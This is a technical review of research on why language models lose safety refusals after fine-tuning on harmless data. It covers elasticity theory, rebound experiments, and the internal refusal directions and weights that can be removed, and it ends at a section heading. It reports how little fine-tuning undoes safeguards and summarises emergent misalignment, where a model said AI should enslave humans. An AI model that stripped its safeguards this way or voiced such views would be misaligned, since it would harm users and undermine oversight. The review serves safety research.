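Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that image classifiers trained on a second task usually remembered the pictures they had learned early in the first task and forgot those they had learned late. The researchers trained ten networks on half of the categories in a collection of photographs, then on the other half. The correlation between learning speed and retention was 0.995, but they calculated it after averaging over groups of pictures, which removes most of the scatter.

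In that experiment the networks saw all the pictures from the beginning, so the ones they learned late were harder. Models learn refusal late because developers train it late, not because it is hard to learn. Even for pictures, difficulty doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes work by Maini and colleagues in which fine-tuning erased examples with wrong labels quickly but unusual examples slowly.

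Ung and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of recency from any inherent fragility of refusal, because only the task learned first can be forgotten. A proper test would train models on refusal and an equally unfamiliar skill, in both orders, and then on the same third task. If recency matters, the behaviour learned second should be forgotten more. If refusal is fragile in itself, it should be forgotten more in both orders.

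The nearest evidence on safety comes from studies that start safety training earlier. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that began safety training at different points in pretraining and then went through harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Under ordinary sampling, the models that began about 20% of the way through stayed safest. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that safety was more stable under later fine-tuning when developers added safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Both results fit the idea that models more easily lose what they learn late. But starting at 20% also leaves time for far more safety training than starting near the end, so the benefit could come from the amount of training rather than its timing.

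## Dataset size and the return to pretraining behaviour

Safety training comes late, and it also uses very little data compared with pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most explicit argument that safety should degrade first. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that the amount of data is the deciding factor. When further training disturbs a model, they expect it to lose what it learned from a small dataset much faster than what it learned from a large one. They call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

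### Training as compression

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Lowering the training loss therefore means storing the training data in fewer bits.

Ji and colleagues write every response as a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the strings in a tree. Each point's weight is the share of responses that pass through it. In their theory, a model of limited size can learn only the top layers. They assume that a larger model learns more layers, so they define capacity as the depth of the tree and use it as a stand-in for the number of parameters. Within those layers, the most common responses get the shortest codes.

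A model trained on two datasets has to use one tree for both. The weights in that joint tree are averages, in proportion to the size of each dataset:

joint weight = (|D₁| × weight in D₁ + |D₂| × weight in D₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

If D₁ is a thousand times larger than D₂, the joint tree is almost a copy of D₁'s tree. The theorem describes how the space needed to store each dataset changes when a small third dataset, representing later fine-tuning, is added. If the pretraining data (D₁) is k times the size of the safety data (D₂), the space needed for the safety data changes faster than the space needed for the pretraining data, by a factor of the order of k.

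### Where the factor comes from

Suppose a model can only answer or refuse. Its pretraining data contains a million responses, 10% of them refusals, and its safety data contains 1,000 responses, all refusals, so k is 1,000. Fine-tuning then adds 100 answers. The share of refusals in the joint tree falls from 10.090% to 10.089%. Each safety response takes 0.000144 more bits to encode, and the average pretraining response takes 0.000000143 fewer, a change about a thousandth as large.

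The reason is that the joint tree had the lowest possible total cost for the two datasets together. At a minimum, a very small change leaves the total where it was, so one dataset gains what the other loses:

|pretraining data| × its change in cost + |safety data| × its change in cost ≈ 0

In the example, both totals are about 0.14 bits. The safety data spreads them over 1,000 responses and the pretraining data over a million.

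This argument is simpler than Ji and colleagues' proof and requires no assumption about how probability is spread over the responses. Their proof assumes a Pareto distribution with a large value of α, the parameter that sets how even the spread is. The order-of-magnitude notation omits a constant that depends on α. For k = 3,000, roughly the ratio of pretraining tokens to safety tokens in Olmo 3, the formulas in the 2024 proof give a factor of about 31 when α is 10 and only 2.2 when α is 50. Even α = 10 is unrealistic, because the rarest response in each dataset would then have 90% of the average probability.

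The 2024 version of the theorem also has the costs of both datasets changing in the same direction, which the balance above rules out. Its proof drops a term as large as the result. In a later version, on the researchers' project page at Peking University, the cost of the pretraining data falls while the cost of the safety data rises, as in the example.

But the balance doesn't determine which dataset is compressed less well. Fine-tuning on more refusals, for example, would improve compression of the safety data. The later version determines the direction of the effect by assuming that the safety data resembles one third of the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data resembles another third. If all three datasets were unrelated, as the 2024 version assumes, fine-tuning would move the joint tree away from the pretraining data and slightly improve compression of the safety data.

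Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring (the larger dataset) less. The analogy is imperfect because both springs stretch, while the changes for the two datasets have opposite signs. A released spring also returns by itself, but a model changes only when someone trains it.

### From the theorem to a trained model

A factor of 1,000 between two changes doesn't show how large either one is, and in the example both were negligible. By the same calculation, 100 harmless examples should have almost no effect on models pretrained on trillions of tokens, yet that many weakened refusal in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

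The joint tree also fails to describe a model that has learned to refuse. In the example, adding 1,000 refusals to the pretraining data raised the refusal rate from 10% to 10.09%, whereas real safety training makes a model refuse most harmful requests. Part of the difference is that a real model's output depends on the prompt. The model can refuse a question about poison and answer one about soup, so refusals compete mainly with the small part of the pretraining text that follows similar prompts.

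The rest of the difference arises because developers train on the safety data last, so the parameters fit it far better than joint compression would allow. The model is then not at the minimum for the two datasets together, so the balance no longer holds, and the curvature account better predicts how much the model forgets.

A model can rapidly forget what it learned from one dataset even when the next dataset is no larger. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot one set of sums after training on another set of the same size. In the study by Zheng, Cai and colleagues, the model seemed to forget facts about one group of people after learning about a new group one-fifth the size. In Ung and colleagues' study, models usually forgot safety tasks more than capability tasks even though most of the datasets were the same size, but pretraining may have provided more data for the capability tasks.

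The theorem also does not depend on a shortage of capacity. The factor k comes from averaging two datasets into one tree, and it does not include the number of layers the model can learn. In Gu and colleagues' work on biographies, by contrast, a larger model could learn rarer facts because it had more capacity.

### Is it easier to go back than forward?

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that a pretrained model should be harder to move away from its original behaviour than back towards it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B for one pass through a dataset, saving a copy of each model after each third. They then collected each copy's responses to new prompts. Training an earlier copy on a later copy's responses counts as going forward, and training a later copy on an earlier copy's counts as going back.

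The table compares the first and third copies. In each cell, the first number is the training loss going back and the second is the loss going forward.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.167, 0.235 | 0.184, 0.235 | 0.234, 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.201, 0.254 | 0.183, 0.243 | 0.239, 0.290 |
| BeaverTails (safe responses) | 0.285, 0.288 | 0.246, 0.261 | 0.228, 0.271 |

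Going back had the lower loss here and in all 18 comparisons between neighbouring copies. The gap was smallest on BeaverTails, the dataset most relevant to safety, where it was under 3% in five of the six Llama 2 comparisons.

The two losses are measured on different target text, though. If the early copies produce more predictable responses, any model would learn those responses more easily, whether it was moving forward or back in fine-tuning. Training an unrelated model on both sets of responses would test this. The experiment also doesn't vary dataset size, and it returns the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model.

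### Rebound after opposing data

The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model will return to its pretraining behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task the examples were positive and negative film reviews from IMDb, and in the other they were safe and unsafe responses from BeaverTails. Separate models scored the outputs for sentiment or safety.

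Models with more positive training started with better scores than models with less. Their scores fell faster after a few negative examples and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial sharp fall. Ji and colleagues attribute the fall to rebound and the slowing to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretraining behaviour.

Training on opposing data can't distinguish a return to pretraining behaviour from ordinary learning, because unsafe examples teach a model to be unsafe, and the decline in safety would slow anyway once the model had learned them. The IMDb experiment also showed the same pattern in reverse, with negative reviews first and positive ones second. That fits a general tendency for recent training to be easy to undo, whichever direction it went.

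The theorem also doesn't predict the main result, that the best-trained models end up worst. In the example with a million pretraining responses, ten times as much safety data would barely change the rise in the cost of each safety response. The spring analogy doesn't predict the result either, since it would suggest that more safety data makes the behaviour stiffer.

Something similar happened when Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. Using saved copies of TinyLlama from one training run, they found a faster initial fall after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion, and a similar trend from 0.1 to 1 trillion. They read this as support for elasticity. But while a larger pretraining dataset raises the ratio k, it makes the safety data's own change smaller: doubling the pretraining data in the example halves it. The later copies had also been through more updates,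 and sharpness may explain part of the effect, as in Watts and colleagues' models. (The researchers also report stronger rebound in larger models, which a later section weighs.)

Dataset size, recency and amount of training all differ between pretraining and safety training, and these experiments don't separate their effects. One test would give models the same number of safety updates but draw them from either 1,000 or 10,000 distinct examples. Another would mix the safety data into pretraining, so that it was equally small but no longer recent. If dataset size is the cause, models should still lose the behaviour learned from the smaller dataset first.

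### An explanation without dataset size

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a rival theory that explains rebound without reference to the amount of pretraining data. It starts from the fact that a training update raises the probability of the target token and lowers the probability of whatever else the model would have produced. If a model mostly refuses, lowering the probability of its current responses mostly makes refusal less likely.

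Let r be the probability of a safe response. In the simplest version of the theory, which treats different tokens as unrelated, one update changes r in proportion to

r(1 − r) × [−r × N_safe + (1 − r) × N_unsafe + match]

N_safe and N_unsafe measure how narrow each kind of response is by summing the squares of the token probabilities. If every refusal starts with the same word, N_safe is 1 at that position, and if refusals start with one of five equally likely words, it is 0.2. The match is positive when the training data looks more like safe responses than unsafe ones, and close to zero when it looks like neither.

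Suppose a model gives safe responses 90% of the time, and its unsafe responses start with ten equally likely words. With unrelated training data, the bracket is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89 if all the refusals start the same way, and −0.17 if they start in five equally likely ways. The uniform refusals should therefore weaken about five times as fast. If the model is mostly unsafe, the sign reverses, so misbehaviour should be just as easy to undo.

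Huang, Chen and Dong tested this on pretrained models that had first received some general instruction training. After safety training, training on unsafe examples quickly returned Llama 3.1 8B to its starting safety rate, however many steps of safety training it had received. Models with emergent misalignment lost most of it after a few steps of training on harmless data. These results confirm the fast return that Ji and colleagues saw, and show that it can also remove bad behaviour.

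The researchers then built four safety datasets, ranging from refusals that all followed a fixed template to refusals in many styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models trained on the narrower datasets lost safety faster than the others. A theory based only on the number of examples doesn't explain this difference. It appeared when the models were trained further on unsafe examples and also on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, which makes this a better test than using opposing data alone. However, all the models had already trained on Alpaca in a warm-up before their safety training, so the second round may have restored an earlier state as well as disturbing the current one.

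A model can return to its old safety scores without returning to its old state. Huang, Chen and Dong took models whose safety scores had fallen back to about the level of the starting model and trained them on safe responses again. The more safety training a model had received the first time, the faster it relearned. The same happened with film reviews and with emergent misalignment, where a few steps of bad data could bring back behaviour that harmless training had apparently removed. Elasticity doesn't explain these results, which suggest that access to the learned behaviour was disturbed more than that the behaviour was erased. The researchers also could not measure the theory's quantities in models this large, so they could only check that behaviour moved in the predicted direction.

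### Does harmless data pull a model back?

The most direct evidence on the return to pretraining behaviour comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned the chat versions of two models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly instruction dataset. The examples were chosen at random, for having the largest gradients, or for having gradients near the median. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

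| Model | Examples used | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closest to their pretrained versions, and those models also answered the most harmful requests. Elasticity predicts this pattern, which appeared here with data that does not oppose safety. But Llama hardly returned to its pretraining behaviour, since even in the worst case it stayed much closer to the chat model than to the pretrained one.

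Answer format may explain much of the shift. Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples were mostly questions with short answers, whereas chat models tend to write long ones. Pretrained models haven't been trained to write at length, so teaching a chat model to answer briefly could bring its predictions closer to the pretrained model's, regardless of any change in refusal. The researchers also checked whether large gradients line up with the direction from the chat model's parameters back to the pretrained ones. They found modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in selected parameters of the last layer and none in the middle layers. They use the finding to choose safer training examples, which works whether or not elasticity is the cause.

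## How far refusal falls after harmless fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues' experiment belongs to a line of research that began in October 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's fine-tuning service) and Llama 2 7B Chat, on ordinary instruction data. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses rated 5 before and after one pass through each dataset.

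| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | Llama 2 7B Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | not tested | 0 | 18.8 |

Openly harmful data did far more damage. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

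The harmless data weakened some refusals more than others. Both models were consistently most likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suspect that the safety data or the pretraining text covered some kinds of harm better than others. The pattern would fit a model that had learned to refuse each kind of harm separately, but it would also fit a model with a single refusal rule that responds more weakly to some kinds.

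### Losses after 100 examples

In 2026, Guo and colleagues found much larger drops in refusal from far less data. They started with the standard chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, plus copies with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned all the parameters on 100 to 5,000 harmless examples. For testing, they used Qi and colleagues' requests, with a different model as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

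| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 67.8 |

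Nearly all the damage comes from the first 100 examples, or 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20). Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca for roughly 400 updates with a step size two-fifths as large, and refusal fell far less, so the number of updates can't explain the difference between the two studies. The models, judges and batch sizes also differed.

Extra safety training gave no reliable protection. The models trained on 256 extra examples ended up less safe than the standard versions, but those trained on 10,000 were never the least safe of the three. Ji and colleagues' rebound theory predicts that the most thoroughly aligned model should end up least safe, which did not happen here.

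The method of safety training made little difference either. A version of Llama that learned refusal through direct preference optimization went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 67.9% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues found a milder effect on two other safety tests, where higher scores are safer. After harmless fine-tuning, the score of the Llama model with 10,000 extra examples fell from 90.5 to 47.0 on StrongReject and from 64.2 to 27.0 on WildChat. The standard Llama model scored 44.8 and 16.0. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the benefit of the extra safety training, but the model still scored above the standard one, whereas on Qi and colleagues' requests it fell below it.

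### Refusal and general knowledge on one scale

The table below compares refusal with other abilities by the share of each score retained, measured from that score's floor. It covers the standard Llama model and counts as a refusal every response that the judge did not label unsafe. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, ARC-Easy covers school science, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

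| Test | Floor (%) | Before (%) | After 100 examples (%) | After 5,000 examples (%) | Share retained after 100 | Share retained after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 93.8 | 24.6 | 28.8 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 25 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 55.4 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, about 26% of refusal remains, compared with 69% of the MMLU score above random guessing. After 5,000 examples, 31% of refusal and 7% of that MMLU score remain. Refusal falls more at first, but general knowledge, as MMLU measures it, later falls further.

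The second half of that result is less certain than the first. After 5,000 examples, the model had kept more of its ability on ARC-Easy and BoolQ than of its refusals. Guo and colleagues used a standard test suite that, by default, scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, and ARC-Easy by comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers. Some of the collapse on MMLU may therefore come from trouble with lettered answers rather than lost knowledge. The reversal also doesn't appear in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, the standard Qwen model had kept 45% of its refusals and 52% of its MMLU score above chance.

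Setting the floor for refusal at zero is also an assumption. If Llama without safety training gave safe responses to 24% of harmful requests, perhaps because it misunderstood them or wrote something irrelevant, the shares of refusal and MMLU retained after 5,000 examples would both be 7%. A badly damaged model may also give answers too poor to count as harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest this is why longer training on Alpaca did not always make their models more harmful, and it could explain why Llama's apparent refusals rose slightly between 100 and 5,000 examples.

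The training was also unusually destructive. After 25 updates, the model had lost nearly a third of the part of its MMLU score above chance, and few developers would keep such a model. Guo and colleagues got far smaller losses at 100 examples with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. A later section discusses LoRA.

The science and news skills that Guo and colleagues trained separately are a fairer comparison than MMLU, and they also held up better than refusal. After 100 harmless examples, the science-trained models kept 80% (Llama) and 93% (Qwen) of their above-chance scores, and the news-trained models kept 86% and 96% of their recall scores. The models with extra safety training kept between 14% and 40% of their refusals. But the models already had most of the science and news ability before they were trained on those skills. Llama's science score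 ended about 15 points below its original level, so the harmless data had damaged an older ability too.

A shortage of storage can't explain these losses. Even 5,000 Alpaca examples contain only about 2 megabytes of text, roughly a thousandth of what an 8-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. Guo and colleagues did not compare models of different widths, so a shortage of dimensions could still explain the losses.

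### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked whether the new data or fine-tuning itself lowers safety. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on the original answers. Each dataset had 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

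Training on the original answers made the model much more likely to fulfil harmful requests, while training on its own answers had a far smaller effect. When trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than it began. Both kinds of training used the same number of updates, and neither dataset contained safety-related questions, so training for a while without examples of refusal is not enough to cause the large loss of safety.

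Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from what is new in the data. They don't mean new subjects, since the models could already answer general questions, but differences in content or format. Another reading is that the model's own answers hardly move its parameters. If y is an answer drawn at random from the model's own probabilities p(y), the average direction of the gradient is

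Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. At the start of training, the model's own answers therefore give the parameters no consistent push in any direction. A control that moved the parameters equally far in both cases would show whether new content matters beyond the distance it moves them.

The paper describes its two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained version of each, so it is also unclear which versions the researchers used. If they used the pretrained versions, the models may have become more harmful partly because fine-tuning was teaching them to follow instructions for the first time.

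*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers also preserves refusal. This would fit the control, because in such training the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

Repeated runs can give quite different results. After four passes through Dolly, copies of Llama 3.2 1B that differed only in their random seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. Differences of a few points in single-run studies may therefore reflect chance. The results for open models also don't carry over directly to hosted ones. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, it became less likely to fulfil harmful requests, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards.

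### What makes the loss larger or smaller

How far refusal falls depends heavily on the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that larger steps and smaller batches generally made Llama 2 less safe after training on Alpaca. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the problem often comes from poor settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and usefulness. They reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by carefully choosing the step size, batch size and number of updates. The model's capacity was the same under both settings, so a shortage of capacity can't explain most of the unsafe responses at 16%.

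The loss of safety also depends on the fine-tuning task. *Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025) compared summarization, code generation, translation and classification, and found that training on code generation and translation weakened safety most. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

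One possible reason for such differences is gradient conflict, in which the update that improves the new task opposes the update that improves safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, according to two methods from earlier research. Attack success rates ended between 53% and 55% with the first method and between 62% and 71% with the second, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second method, the model with the most safety training had a higher attack success rate than it did with random examples. Conflict may influence how much safety is lost, but choosing low-conflict examples did not keep the models safe.

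Safety training also seems to hold up less well when its data resembles the later fine-tuning data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes experiments that started from pretrained models so that the researchers could choose the safety data. The attack success rate was up to 10.33% higher with safety data that resembled the later task than with data that differed from it. The researchers measured similarity from the model's internal activity, so the result fits the idea that tasks interfere when they use overlapping features. That overlap need not come from a shortage of dimensions.

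Researchers also use measures of this kind to find the harmless examples that damage safety most. *DataShield* (2026), for example, aims to identify them before fine-tuning so that developers can filter them out.

Training a model to handle a new kind of input can be especially damaging to refusal. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2 7B Chat to answer questions about images, after removing training examples that automatic filters had flagged as unsafe. The attack success rate on text-only requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the model's other language abilities stayed about the same. On harmful requests that included images, the rate was 96.2%.

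Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that refusal did not weaken because vision took up its capacity. When they added safety examples that included images to the training data, the attack success rate on requests with images fell to 3.1%, and the model's visual skills hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore had room for both vision and refusal. The rate on text-only requests remained high, at 44.8%, perhaps because the added safety examples all involved images.

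### Damage or generalisation

Fine-tuning on harmless data might reduce refusals without damaging the model's ability to refuse. Training on Alpaca and Dolly rewards the model for answering, and it might overgeneralise and learn to answer everything. Lee and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Llama 2 refused 68.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, before its vision training and 19.6% afterwards. This 48-point drop is close to the 44-point rise in the attack success rate on harmful text requests. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the model became more willing to answer in general, rather than losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

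Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it would otherwise refuse can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. Ordinary data contains few such requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 3% of requests from a cleaned version of Alpaca. After LoRA training on 1,000 ordinary examples from this dataset, its average harm rating on one safety test rose from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Learning to stop refusing harmless requests is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw after training on 100 random examples, about three of which the model would have refused.

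A broader version of the explanation could still be right. The examples might teach a style of answering, such as starting every reply directly, that leaves less opportunity to refuse. This would also explain why training on a model's own answers does little harm, since they don't teach it a new style. To distinguish this from ordinary damage, researchers would need to train on unfamiliar content in the model's usual style, and on familiar content in a new style.

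Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic example of a model generalising from narrow training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned responses, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned responses to these questions.

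Emergent misalignment is a different problem from the loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Neither did models trained on secure code, which is closer to ordinary harmless data, or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. Emergent misalignment therefore can't explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakens refusal, but it does show that a narrow dataset can change behaviour far beyond its subject.

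It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among the largest. Stopping training early usually prevented it and preserved most of the new skill, but Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a reliable remedy. Both studies found the effect more often in larger or more capable models, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of capacity caused it.

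## Why refusal is easily displaced inside the model

A model can lose most of its refusals within 25 updates on harmless data and still keep most of its knowledge. One explanation is that pretraining already teaches the model about poisons and fraud, and probably also how to recognise a request for help with either. Safety training would then add very little, mostly a narrow link from recognising harm to refusing, and a small change to the parameters could break that link without damaging the knowledge it connects.

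### Where the idea came from

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities a model already has. They trained small models to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a. Models that had seldom counted b's in pretraining learned the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. The researchers could still read the number of a's from the models' internal activity.

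In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusing but not for following ordinary instructions. In the chat versions of Llama 2, these were about 3% of the weights. Freezing them during fine-tuning helped protect refusal only when the fine-tuning was slight. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism.

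Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a chat model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Strengthening that direction made models refuse even harmless instructions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues found safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

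### Recognising harm without refusing

If safety training only links recognising harm to refusing, a model should represent the two separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models do, by comparing internal activity at the end of the user's request with activity after the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply begins. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but after the formatting tokens it resembled its activity for harmless requests that it answers.

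Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a particular harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the direction for harmfulness changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the direction for refusal usually left it at no. Either change made the model refuse the request itself. They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented harm. That training deliberately targeted refusal, so the result doesn't show that training on harmless data has the same effect.

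Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions that lack necessary details, and of tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the kinds of refusal are related but distinct. Most of the directions were measured against the same set of harmless prompts, which would make them look more alike than they are. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

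But strengthening any of Joad and colleagues' directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness vary more between kinds of harm than the directions for refusal do. A model may therefore recognise fraud and malware in different ways but refuse both through largely the same mechanism.

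### What the Fisher matrix measures

Guo and colleagues tried to locate the link in the parameters. They used the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. For each prompt, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a chosen answer, then averaged over N prompts:

F = (1/N) × Σ g gᵀ

If the answers are drawn from the model's own predictions, a small parameter change Δ shifts those predictions by a KL divergence of about ½ ΔᵀFΔ. F then plays the same role as the curvature matrix H in the forgetting bound. Each eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive the predictions are to parameter changes along one direction, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness.

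The full matrix would have billions of rows, so Guo and colleagues computed a separate one for each of the model's weight matrices. They used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest eigenvalue was 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27.1% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%.

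Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than answering science questions does. However, refusals vary less than answers to science questions, so their gradients should point in more similar directions. A fairer comparison would use a harmless behaviour whose responses are as uniform as refusals, such as always replying with the same greeting.

Guo and colleagues then tracked the sharpness through training. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples reduced the sharpness for refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose to 11.2 times its previous value in the last-layer matrix that adds the output of that layer's neurons to the residual stream. For science questions, it rose to only 1.2 times its previous value in the same matrix. The researchers conclude that harmless fine-tuning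 makes the late part of the refusal mechanism fragile.

The rise in sharpness could instead result from the loss of refusal. Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals as the chosen answers, rather than answers sampled from the model, and the gradient for a fixed answer grows as that answer becomes less likely. If a model refuses with probability p, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of refusing, the gradient for a refusal is 1 − p. The measured value is the square of that gradient, (1 − p)², while the true sensitivity is p(1 − p). When p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, the measured value increases by a factor of 8,100 and the true sensitivity by a factor of about 9.

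Anything that made the model refuse less could therefore raise the measured sharpness. The same reasoning explains why extra safety training lowered sharpness so much, especially as the 100 harmful prompts came from the data used for that training. It also explains the small increase for science, since the model still answered most of those questions correctly. This reasoning doesn't readily explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose in the last one, so the location of the change may be more informative than its size.

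### Following refusal through the layers

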